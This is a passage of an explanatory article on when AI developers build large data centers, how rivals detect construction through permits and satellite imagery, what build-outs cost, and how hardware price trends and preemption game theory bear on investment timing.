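# When AI developers build large data centers, and whether rivals can see them coming

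## What a compute build-out consists of, and what rivals can see

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computer chips specialized for training and running AI models. Compute is the usual word for the capacity of those chips. The companies that develop the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (xAI in older sources), build or rent these sites. People in the industry measure the size of a site by its electrical power. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of the sites, ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first in late November 2026, with computers that can draw 1,246 megawatts, a little more than a gigawatt. A gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle.

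Sources report a data center's power capacity as either IT power, which is what the computing equipment alone can draw, or total facility power. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses, and is 20 to 50 percent higher.

A compute build-out is a single large investment in land, power, buildings and chips. It is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets, and at the largest sites it costs tens of billions of dollars. A developer can commit early and have the compute before its rivals, or wait and perhaps get more chips for the same money. Its rivals face the same choice and can watch what it builds. The order in which the parts of a site are built affects how much rivals learn and how soon.

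### From a plot of land to working chips

OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, is a convenient example because many of its dates are public. Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

Developers first spend money on a site and electricity, and electricity is harder to get. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects. Some developers therefore build their own gas-fired power plants. Backing out at this stage costs little, unless the developer has already bought turbines. Developers typically file applications in several regions at once and keep only the most viable, according to bank research cited in Goldman (2026), *Americans are rallying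 against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*. According to a count in the same article, AI companies had announced 3,969 new data centers in the United States and had 802 under construction.

An announcement is therefore poor evidence of a build-out. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Fermi America raised $746 million for a campus planned at 11 gigawatts and later at 17. By April 2026 the company had cleared land but had not started any buildings.

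Permits give more detail. A large site normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators and any gas turbines, and the application often contains blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Filing costs little compared with construction, and the applicant can still drop the plan. Cleanview found that Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt power plant at Abilene five months before the public announcement of Stargate, and got approval six days later. Anyone reading Texas permit files could have learned of the plant before the press did. Other local governments publish less, and some sites have no permits online.

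Land clearing is usually the first thing visible from above, and Epoch AI generally dates the start of construction from it. Clearing costs little and commits the developer to little. At Lordstown, Ohio, another Stargate location, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found some cleared land but no large-scale data center construction. The stages also overlap. Ground work at Abilene began in late May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, some months before Crusoe applied for the power plant and half a year before it ordered the first turbines.

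Developers spend serious money when they build the shell, the building itself. Cleanview estimates that a "powered shell", a data center without its chips, costs $9 to 11 billion per gigawatt. A developer can't move a hall once it is built, but it can stop before building the next one or let another company take over. Crusoe cut its plans for a site called Goodnight from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene in March 2026, and Microsoft took the capacity. A developer that stops loses less if another tenant wants the space, so the loss may be modest while demand is as high as it was in 2026.

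From above, a roofed data center shell can look like a warehouse, but observers can identify it by the chillers or cooling towers, rows of backup generators, and substation around it. AI chips need this much cooling because they sit so close together. A rack of Nvidia's recent servers draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Amazon, however, cools its standard buildings with outside air and puts no large fans around them.

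The chips arrive near the end. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, about a year after the clearing began and three months before the first building was fully running. The delivery isn't visible from above. Chips are easier to redeploy than buildings, since the owner can move them or rent them out. SpaceXAI rented its entire older Memphis site to Anthropic in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. But chips lose value as better ones come to market, so an owner who changes its mind late will not get all its money back.

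The last step is first operation, and observers often have to infer when it happens. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, for fitting out the halls and connecting the racks, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

### What the visible part costs

Epoch AI's cost model puts capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion, and construction, which covers the facility, land and utility works, accounts for $12 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave an earlier figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, a narrower measure than IT power. The two figures nearly agree when converted to the same measure.

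Construction, the part rivals can see, comes first and makes up about a third of the total cost. For Abilene, the model implies roughly $10 billion of construction and $21 billion of servers and networks. In late July 2026, four of the eight buildings there had roofs but were not confirmed to be operating. Outsiders could see those buildings but could only guess whether the roughly $11 billion of equipment meant for them had arrived, until Oracle told investors in September that it had handed over six of the eight.

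The imbalance is even larger in annual cost, because servers wear out or go out of date sooner than buildings. Epoch AI estimates annual cost by multiplying capital cost by 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for facilities. Applied to the figures above, this gives about $6.2 billion a year for the equipment inside and $1.6 billion for everything around it.

On-site power plants, by contrast, raise the share of the cost that rivals can see. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants but not chips. If he and Epoch AI measure capacity the same way, the visible share rises from about a third to a little over two fifths.

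Chips that are delivered late may have been ordered much earlier. Because chips are scarce, a developer has reason to sign a contract for them long before it has anywhere to put them, and that contract leaves no trace at the site. The usual construction sequence can also change. In 2025 Meta installed chips in large fabric tents while the permanent buildings were still unfinished, according to *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a report by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring.

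### How long it takes

Build time here means the time from the start of construction to first operation. The table compares Abilene with three other sites, with dates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Huawei Horinger*. Many of the dates of first operation are estimates.

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Build time | IT power reached later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
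| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months | 946 MW, June 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months | 910 MW, March 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 824 MW, November 2026 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months | 170 MW, August 2026 |

Colossus 2 had a head start because SpaceXAI began next to an existing building. Goldman puts the typical time for a data center at 18 to 24 months.

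Reaching a full gigawatt takes longer. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated, partly from forecasts, that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power. The one-year figure was a projection for Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's later readings imply that the site reached a gigawatt 13 to 16 months after clearing began. New Carlisle took about 25 months by Cleanview's dating. Abilene needs its last two buildings to reach a gigawatt, which puts its total at about 29 months.

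Whether construction is speeding up depends on which projects one counts. Across 138 projects, SynMax found that the median build in 2025 was five months shorter than in older planning models. Goldman reports a forecast that only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 will open on time. Historically, 72 percent of data center capacity has done so. The two findings are compatible because SynMax's figure covers projects that broke ground, while construction has not started on much of the capacity in the forecast.

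### Who watches, and why

The closest rivals are other developers. In a 2026 memo, an OpenAI executive, Denise Dresser, told employees that the company had secured compute sooner than Anthropic and had "a real structural advantage". Cleanview, which reports the memo, adds that Amazon's site for Anthropic reached a gigawatt in March 2026, when it had five times Abilene's capacity. A developer that knows when a rival's capacity will open can judge how long a lead will last and whether to hurry or enlarge its own project. Rival developers also buy from the same suppliers. When developers turned to gas turbines derived from jet engines to avoid the queue for larger ones, the wait for the smaller turbines grew too.

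States are rivals too. Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centers would take about 5 percent of generating capacity in the United States and 2.5 percent in China, but 25 percent in Japan and 90 percent in Britain. At that scale, the contest is mainly between the United States and China. Compute limits how large a model a country's companies can train, so a government that can count another country's sites can roughly judge how far ahead or behind it is. For instance, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A government would need the same kind of count to check whether another country was keeping to an agreement on compute.

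### Four things an outsider may learn

Detecting a data center can mean learning that construction is under way, that the building is an AI data center, whose it is, or how much compute it will hold. Outsiders usually learn these things at different times and from different evidence.

Construction is the easiest to establish, since the edge of freshly cleared land usually stands out in satellite images, as Epoch AI notes.

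A building's purpose takes longer to identify, and it can change. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began in 2017 as a conventional data center and turned to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Observers in 2017 could not have identified it as an AI site. Huawei broke ground on three zones at Horinger on the same day in October 2023, but only two of them later got the amount of cooling that AI chips need.

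Several companies may be involved in one data center. A permit may name the builder or the landowner, while a second company owns the chips and a third uses them, as at Abilene. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software firm Cursor share Colossus 2. A rival developer cares most about who uses the chips, which is often the hardest thing to find out because rental contracts tend to be secret.

A data center's compute depends on its power and the type of chip it uses. Outsiders can estimate power from permits and cooling equipment (a later section covers how accurately), but ranking sites by power alone can give the wrong order. New Carlisle has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and Abilene has 824, yet Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has more compute, equivalent to about 1,019,000 Nvidia H100 chips compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. Abilene runs newer Nvidia chips, while New Carlisle runs Amazon's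 Trainium2.

Each of the four has its own detection delay, the time from the start of construction until an outsider notices. The warning time is the build time minus this delay. At Abilene, someone who saw the first clearing had 16 months' warning that a large building was coming, while someone who waited for the June 2025 satellite image, which showed chillers in place beside the first building, had three months.

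### The vocabulary of timing

Economists study such decisions with timing games, models in which each player chooses when to act and each player's payoff depends on when the others act. A small example with invented numbers introduces the main terms.

Suppose two developers can each build this year or next. Chips will be cheaper next year, so a developer with no rival would wait until then. The date it would choose without a rival is its stand-alone time. If both wait, each earns 10. If one builds now and the other waits, the early one earns 12 and the late one earns 6. If both build now, each earns 8.

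In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own plan. The developers are not in equilibrium if both plan to wait, because either could raise its payoff from 10 to 12 by building now. Both building now is an equilibrium, since a developer that switched to waiting would drop from 8 to 6. The two therefore invest at the same time without any agreement, which is called clustering, and each earns less than if both had waited. Each invests sooner than it otherwise would in order to get ahead of its rival, which is called preemption.

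In the sequential version, developer A chooses first, and B sees that choice before making its own. We can solve this version by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. If A has built, B earns 8 by building and 6 by waiting, so B builds. If A has waited, B earns 12 by building and 10 by waiting, so B still builds. A can predict that B will build either way. A would earn 6 by waiting and 8 by building, so it builds now.

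The whole example depends on the 12, the reward for being early, which exists only if the late developer cannot catch up quickly. A rival that notices the cleared land after one month and builds just as fast will open one month behind, plus the time it needs to decide and to find a site and power. Where a grid connection takes up to seven years, most of that gap has little to do with how soon the rival noticed.

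## Hardware prices and the case for waiting

The developers in that example knew that chips would be cheaper next year. For a long time, real buyers could also count on falling prices. In 2026 they could still expect each new generation of chips to give more computing per dollar, but servers already on the market were getting more expensive to buy, and chips several years old were getting more expensive to rent. How long a developer without rivals should wait depends on which of these price changes it faces.

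### The long fall in the price of performance

Since 2023, price-performance (the computing capacity that one dollar of hardware buys) has grown by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI gets this figure by adding up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The uncertainty range is 36 to 66 percent. Growth used to be slower, with price-performance doubling every 2.3 to 3 years in Epoch AI's older data on graphics chips, depending on which chips were counted.

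Almost all of the gain comes from new generations of chips. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and still cost about $26,000 in 2025. The GB300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance.

The gains therefore come in spurts. From early 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year, so buyers gained little by waiting. But a buyer that waited from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 could get nearly twice the performance per dollar by buying a Blackwell chip instead of an H100.

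Buyers also pay different prices. Google designs its own chips and pays a manufacturing partner to make them, while most of its rivals pay Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. But the TPU figure is based on what Google pays for the chip, and an outside customer would probably pay more.

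Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so its model uses the same cost of $38 billion per gigawatt whichever chips are installed. But Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubled about every two years. A developer that waits will therefore pay about as much per gigawatt but get more compute.

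### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's price series ends in December 2025, just as memory was becoming scarce. AI servers need large amounts of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and of high-bandwidth memory, a stacked form of DRAM that sits next to the AI chip. The research firm TrendForce found that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). They rose another 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts forecast a further 58 to 63 percent for the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*. If that forecast held, prices more than quadrupled in nine months. The increases have since slowed. TrendForce expected a rise of 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026,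 partly because long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

Higher memory prices have pushed up the price of whole servers. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that some of Nvidia's largest customers would in many cases pay over 15 percent more for systems shipped from early 2027. The reported increase applies to Blackwell systems and to the next generation, Vera Rubin. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*.

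The brokerage Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin will cost about $47 billion, up from $40.5 billion for the previous generation, according to Exame's *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026). If so, cost per watt is no longer flat. The estimate partly depends on Bernstein's assumption that high-bandwidth memory will more than triple in price by the time Vera Rubin ships in volume.

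Performance should rise faster than cost, though. Bernstein estimates that a Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the computing speed of a Blackwell rack, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Morgan Stanley estimates the price at $7.8 million a rack, against about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Together, the two estimates imply that a given amount of performance will cost roughly 45 percent less than before. At Bernstein's higher price of $9.1 million a rack, it would cost about 35 percent less. Nvidia, which sells the systems, claims a much larger drop, to a tenth of the cost per unit of AI output, according to Hsiao's *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

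Rents for existing chips also rose. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour in October 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports.

The size of the rise over the whole year is less certain. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from the data provider Ornn, and news outlets reported them differently. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and H200 rents 160 percent. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), from a Russian technology site, gives the increases as 54 and 143 percent. The Russian article may have confused two measures, because Asianet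 Newsable uses 143 percent to describe how far the strongest rents stood above a steady six-year decline.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though newer and more expensive models joined the listings over the same period.

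### When a buyer without rivals should invest

Suppose a buyer can make one investment, whenever it chooses. The investment costs K today, and its price falls at a yearly rate a. Once bought, it earns a profit of p every year. The buyer discounts future money at a yearly rate r, which we can think of as the interest its money earns until it invests.

A short delay has one cost and two benefits. Per year of delay, the buyer loses the profit p. It keeps its money and earns rK on it, and it saves aK because the price has dropped. While p is smaller than aK + rK, the buyer gains by waiting a little longer. As K falls, the benefits shrink, and the buyer should invest when they no longer exceed the lost profit:

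p = (a + r)K

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, derive a more general version of this condition for the stand-alone time. Their illustration starts from a price of 20,000, with a = 0.24 and r = 0.10. These are continuous rates, so a price that falls at 0.24 drops by about 21 percent in a year. The date follows from the rule:

T = (1/a) × ln[(a + r) × starting price / p]

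| Yearly profit | Stand-alone time | Price at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 11.4 years | 1,294 |
| 300 | 13.0 years | 882 |
| 150 | 15.9 years | 441 |

The waits are long because the starting price is very high relative to the profit. The example also shows that a buyer should keep waiting even after the investment becomes profitable. At 10 percent, a profit of 440 a year forever is worth 4,400 today. The price falls to 4,400 after 6.3 years, and buying is profitable from then on. But the price is still falling by about a fifth a year, so the buyer does better by waiting another five years.

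When hardware prices fall faster, a buyer needs a higher profit to justify buying at today's price, but the best date to buy comes sooner because the price gets low enough earlier. Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year corresponds to a = 0.40, and at that rate the buyer with a profit of 440 would invest after 7.8 years instead of 11.4.

### The rule applied to one gigawatt

We can apply the same reasoning to a one-gigawatt data center, using Epoch AI's figures of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. This illustrative calculation assumes that only the price of servers and networks changes, that the discount rate is 10 percent, and that nothing wears out. Profit here means the site's yearly earnings after running costs but before any payment for the hardware and buildings.

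A year's delay saves 10 percent of $38 billion, or $3.8 billion, in interest. If server prices fall at a rate of 0.24 a year, the delay saves another $6.2 billion on servers. A short delay therefore pays unless the site would earn more than about $10.0 billion a year. If server prices instead rise 10 percent a year, the delay adds $2.6 billion to the cost of servers, and the threshold drops to about $1.2 billion.

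| Change in server prices | A short delay pays if yearly profit is below |
|---|---|
| Falling at 0.40 (Epoch AI's trend since 2023) | $14.2 billion |
| Falling at 0.24 | $10.0 billion |
| Flat | $3.8 billion |
| Rising at 0.10 | $1.2 billion |

If server prices rose by more than about 15 percent a year, the threshold would fall below zero, and the developer would do better to buy immediately even if the site earned nothing in its first year. Nvidia's customers reportedly face an increase of about that size, but it is only one increase, and nobody knows whether another will follow.

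The row that applies depends on what the developer would buy later. The top two rows apply to a developer that wants a fixed amount of compute and can get the next generation of chips when it arrives. It would also save on construction, because newer chips need less power for the same work. If the $12 billion construction cost also fell at 0.24, the threshold would be $12.9 billion. The last row applies to a developer that would buy the same servers later at a higher price.

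Current rents give a rough idea of what a one-gigawatt site might earn. Bernstein estimates that such a site holds about 3,557 Vera Rubin racks of 72 chips each. If every chip earned Sarı's median of $5.45 an hour all year, the site would take in about $12 billion and pay about $1.3 billion for electricity, leaving about $11 billion. With Bernstein's higher costs for servers and buildings, the threshold is $12.5 billion if server prices fall at a rate of 0.24 and $1.5 billion if they rise at a rate of 0.10. At $11 billion, waiting would be slightly better in the first case and much worse in the second. The $11 billion could be much too low or much too high, because a new chip should rent for more than the median but no operator rents out every chip all the time.

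The calculation also holds profit constant, which is doubtful. The shortage that raised server prices in 2026 raised rents too, and both are reasons to buy sooner. When chips become plentiful again, a developer that waited may pay less for its servers but also earn less from them.

### Earlier work on waiting for better computers

Astronomers at the University of Arizona asked a similar question in 1999, half as a joke. Should a researcher with a fixed budget and a very long calculation buy a computer now, or wait and buy a faster one for the same money? Their paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues), assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

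If the calculation would take N months on today's machine and the researcher waits s months, it finishes after s + N × 2^(−s/18) months. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best delay of 26 × ln(N/26) months. For any calculation shorter than 26 months, this is negative, so the researcher should start at once. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best delay is a year. The new machine then needs 26 months, so the work finishes about three months earlier than if it had started right away.

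The 26 months are one over the growth rate of computing power, or 18 months divided by the natural logarithm of 2. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula for how long a developer should spend training one AI model. It assumes that the developer has a fixed budget and wants to do as much computation as possible by a deadline. Starting earlier gives the developer more time but worse chips. If price-performance grows at a rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. With the paper's estimate of 0.281 a year, that is about 3.6 years.

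Better algorithms are another reason to start later, because a developer may have to commit to a training method at the outset. When Sevilla and colleagues added software progress, the best length for a training run fell to 1.2 years. With newer growth rates for hardware and software, Epoch AI gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

In the simplest version of the model, growing budgets are a further reason to wait. The effect disappears if the developer can add new chips during a run, because it can then spend each year's money as it arrives. The same is true of data centers, so a company whose budget grows every year can buy now and still buy better chips later.

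Developers can't use either model to decide when to build, because both stop at the end of the computation and leave out what the data center earns afterward. The models do help developers plan backward from a target date. Suppose a developer wants to finish an 8.6-month training run at the end of 2029. It needs working chips by mid-April of that year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a build time of about 2.1 years for a gigawatt site, so the developer would have to break ground around March 2027.

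Sevilla and colleagues also considered renting chips. A developer that rents should wait as long as possible, then use a very large number of chips for a short time just before its deadline. This works only if someone has enough spare chips to rent out. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and that customers who already had capacity would not give it up.

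### Waiting to learn about demand

The discussion so far assumes that the buyer knows its future profit, but a developer that commits tens of billions of dollars does not know how much people will pay for AI in five years. It may gain by waiting even if hardware prices never change, because it can learn more about demand before it spends. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler leave uncertainty out of their model, but they note the standard result from this literature that greater uncertainty about profit makes the option more valuable and strengthens the tendency to delay.

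An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion whether it is built this year or next. Demand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and everyone will find out which in a year. If demand is strong, the site earns $8 billion a year forever, which is worth $80 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. If demand is weak, it earns $1 billion a year, which is worth $10 billion. The average of the two is $45 billion, so building now has an expected gain of $7 billion.

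If the developer waits a year, it builds only if demand is strong. This gives it a one-half chance of gaining $42 billion, which is worth about $19 billion today after discounting. Waiting is worth $12 billion more than building now, even though the developer gives up a year of profit, because it avoids building a site that would lose money.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if the developer can get its money back. If it could sell the site for $30 billion after a weak first year, the expected gain from building now would rise from $7 billion to about $16 billion, and most of the case for waiting would be gone. A developer might have hoped for that price in 2026, when rents were rising and other companies were ready to take over unwanted capacity. But weak demand for AI affects every buyer at once, so a developer that needs to sell because of it will find few companies willing to pay $30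 billion.

Rents can change fast, too. Tunguz reports that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in about six weeks in the spring of 2026. A developer that waits for a clearer view of demand may have to wait a long time, and a few months of high rents are weak evidence about the next five years.

### Depreciation

The simple rule treats an investment as permanent, but servers wear out. Companies write off their servers over five or six years, and Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. The stand-alone times of 11 to 16 years therefore don't predict actual purchases, since two or three sets of servers would wear out in that time.

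For a buyer that replaces its servers as they wear out, the rule becomes p = (a + r + d)K, where d is the share of the equipment that wears out each year. The rule includes d because waiting also postpones the wear. If a sixth of the $26 billion in servers wears out each year, each threshold rises by $4.3 billion, from $10.0 billion to $14.4 billion with falling prices and from $1.2 billion to $5.5 billion with rising ones. These are upper estimates, because accountants choose a six-year life partly on the expectation that better chips will make the old ones uncompetitive, and the falling price already accounts for some of that loss.

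Rents in 2026 suggest that servers were losing value more slowly than assumed in the accounts. According to Asianet Newsable, Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every chip it tracked were at least 9 percent higher than they would have been under a steady six-year decline. The firm invests in technology companies, so it has an interest in good news about them. A single year of shortage is also weak evidence about how long chips last.

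### Supply queues

When supply is short, a buyer that waits may have to join a queue, and none of these calculations include that delay. SK hynix, one of the three large makers of memory, said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026. In August 2026 TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, still couldn't meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware.

A queue of constant length has little effect on the case for waiting, except that the developer has to order earlier. But if the queue is growing, each month of delay in ordering sets the data center back by more than a month. The growing wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia is an extreme case. A developer that applied in 2022 could expect power in 2024, while one that applied in 2024 might have to wait until 2031, so applying two years later could delay operation by seven years. For most sites, that delay would outweigh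 any saving on chips.

A developer can, however, apply for power and put up the buildings first, then choose its chips a year or more later. This lets it take advantage of lower prices or better chips without losing its place in the queue for electricity. The plan is riskier when chips are scarce, because a developer that orders too late may have a finished building but no chips to install.

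## Why rivals who see each other may invest at the same time

In the first section's example, two developers could build only this year or next, and both built this year. If firms can choose any date, the result depends on how many are competing. The standard theory assumes that each firm sees a rival's investment immediately, that investments can't be undone, and that the price of investing keeps falling. Under these conditions, two firms usually invest years apart. Three or more may invest at the same time without agreeing to, even though each would earn more if fewer firms invested alongside it.

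### Two firms

Most later work builds on the model in Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In it, two identical firms decide when to adopt a new technology, and a firm earns more while it is the only adopter than after its rival adopts it too.

We can illustrate the argument with the numbers from Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler that the previous section used for a single buyer. The price starts at 20,000 and falls at a rate of 0.24 a year, and the discount rate is 0.10. A firm earns 440 a year while it is alone in the market and 300 once both firms have invested. We calculated the dates and payoffs below from the paper's parameters and discounted the payoffs to year zero.

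The follower, the firm that invests second, has nobody left to race, so it invests at its stand-alone time for a profit of 300, which is 13.0 years. Its payoff is 577.

The leader can predict this, so it knows that it will be alone until year 13.0. Its best date would be year 11.4, which would give it a payoff of 611. But both firms would rather have 611 than 577. If one plans to invest in year 11.4, the other gains by going slightly earlier, which gives its rival a reason to go earlier still. Each step forward means paying a higher price, and the race stops at the date where the extra profit from being alone only just covers the extra price:

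(p₁/r) × (e^(−r·t₁) − e^(−r·t₂)) = c(t₁) − c(t₂)

Here p₁ is the yearly profit of a firm that is alone, t₁ and t₂ are the dates of the two investments, and c(t) is the price at date t, discounted to year zero. In the example, t₁ is 10.1 years, and at that date the leader also gets 577, so neither firm cares which role it has. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization.

The follower waits to respond because the price is still falling fast. If it invested in year 10.1 instead of year 13.0, it would earn 274 more in profit but pay 402 more for the investment. The two firms therefore invest almost three years apart, even though each sees exactly what the other does.

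### When two firms wait together

Fudenberg and Tirole also found an equilibrium, which they call "late" adoption, in which both firms wait a long time and then invest together. It requires the gain from preemption to be small. More exactly, as Steg (2016) explains in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, each firm must earn at least as much from investing together as it would from investing before its rival at the best moment.

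*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2016), also by the same economist, gives parameters for such a case. Multiplied by a thousand, the investment's price starts at 1,000 and falls at a rate of 0.08 a year, with a discount rate of 2 percent. Each firm earns 6 a year before anyone invests. When one firm invests, its profit rises to 22 and its rival's drops to zero. When both have invested, each earns 12.

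If these firms race, the leader invests in year 13.1 and the follower in year 26.5, and each gets 352. If both wait and invest in year 35.2, each gets 419. A firm that invested earlier than that would get at most 410, by investing in year 22.9, so neither has a reason to go first.

Both firms wait because each already has an income that its rival can destroy by investing first. Investing together raises a firm's profit only from 6 to 12, so neither is in a hurry. If one firm invested first, the other could raise its profit from zero to 12 by following, so it would do so fairly soon and shorten the time the first firm had the investment to itself. The two firms wait almost nine years longer than the follower would in a race, although someone who saw them invest in the same week might suspect a race.

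Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler exclude this outcome by assuming that a firm's income before it invests does not depend on what its rivals do. With profits of 440 and 300, the best joint date is then year 13.0, which pays each firm 577. Investing before the rival, in year 11.4, pays 611, so the firms would not keep to any plan to wait together.

The assumption fits a new market that nobody serves yet better than it fits AI developers, who already sell access to their models and may lose some of those customers to a rival's new data center. In theory, then, developers could all hold back. But each would have to trust the others to wait, and the race is also an equilibrium.

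### Three firms

Suppose a third firm can also invest, and each firm earns 150 a year once all three have invested. The last firm to invest has no one left to race, so it invests at its stand-alone time, 15.9 years.

Before that, two firms compete to be second, because the second investor earns 300 a year until the third invests. This competition brings the second investment forward to year 10.98, when being second and being third both pay 216.

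A firm that invested first would therefore be alone only until year 10.98. But even a firm that could earn 440 a year forever would rather wait until its stand-alone time, year 11.4. Investing a year ahead of the second firm would bring in 154 of extra profit but cost 194 more, so no firm wants to go first.

The first investment cannot come after year 10.98 either. If all three firms were still waiting after that date, each would prefer being second to being third and would gain by investing slightly sooner than the others. The first two investments therefore both happen in year 10.98, and the race to be second removes the reward for being first.

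The table compares this case with the two-firm game and with two others from the paper.

| Yearly profit with one, two and three investors | First investment | Second | Third | Payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440, 300 (two firms) | 10.1 years | 13.0 years | none | 577 |
| 440, 300, 150 | 10.98 years | 10.98 years | 15.9 years | 216 |
| 440, 280.2, 150 | 11.4 years | 11.4 years | 15.9 years | 216 |
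| 440, 240, 150 | 10.5 years | 12.4 years | 15.9 years | 216 |

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler give a cutoff of 280.2 for the profit each firm earns when two have invested. Below that, being second is worth less, so the race for second place comes later and a firm can again gain by going first. At the cutoff, a second investor reduces the first's yearly profit by 36 percent, so firms can cluster even when they reduce each other's profits. The cutoff also depends on what each firm earns when three have invested. If that were 200 instead of 150, the race to be second would be weaker and the cutoff would rise to about 311. Profits of 440 for a single investor and 300 each for two would then no longer produce a cluster.

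Adding the third firm brings the second investment forward by two years but delays the first by almost one, so more rivals need not mean an earlier start. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) proves a related result for a market in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Increasing the number of competitors beyond two does not bring the first entry forward, and every later entry comes earlier than would be best for society.

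### Any number of firms

The same reasoning gives a procedure for any number of firms, which Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler state as an algorithm:

1. The last firm invests at its stand-alone time.
2. For each earlier place in the order, take the yearly profit that goes with that place and find its stand-alone time. If the next firm invests at or before that time, the two invest together.
3. Otherwise, the earlier firm invests at the date where its extra profit from being ahead of the next firm just covers the higher price.

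We can find each firm's investment date by working backward through the order in which firms invest. Several firms invest at the same time if their successive profits are close enough, and these clusters can form anywhere in the order except at the end. All firms get the same payoff, which is called rent equalization. Fudenberg and Tirole found that this can fail with more than two firms, but it holds here because of the assumption about income before investing.

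In the paper's example with five firms, the price falls at a rate of 0.40, which happens to match the trend in AI hardware since 2023. Yearly profit is fixed at 340 with one investor, 320 with two, 280 with four and 270 with five, and only the profit with three varies.

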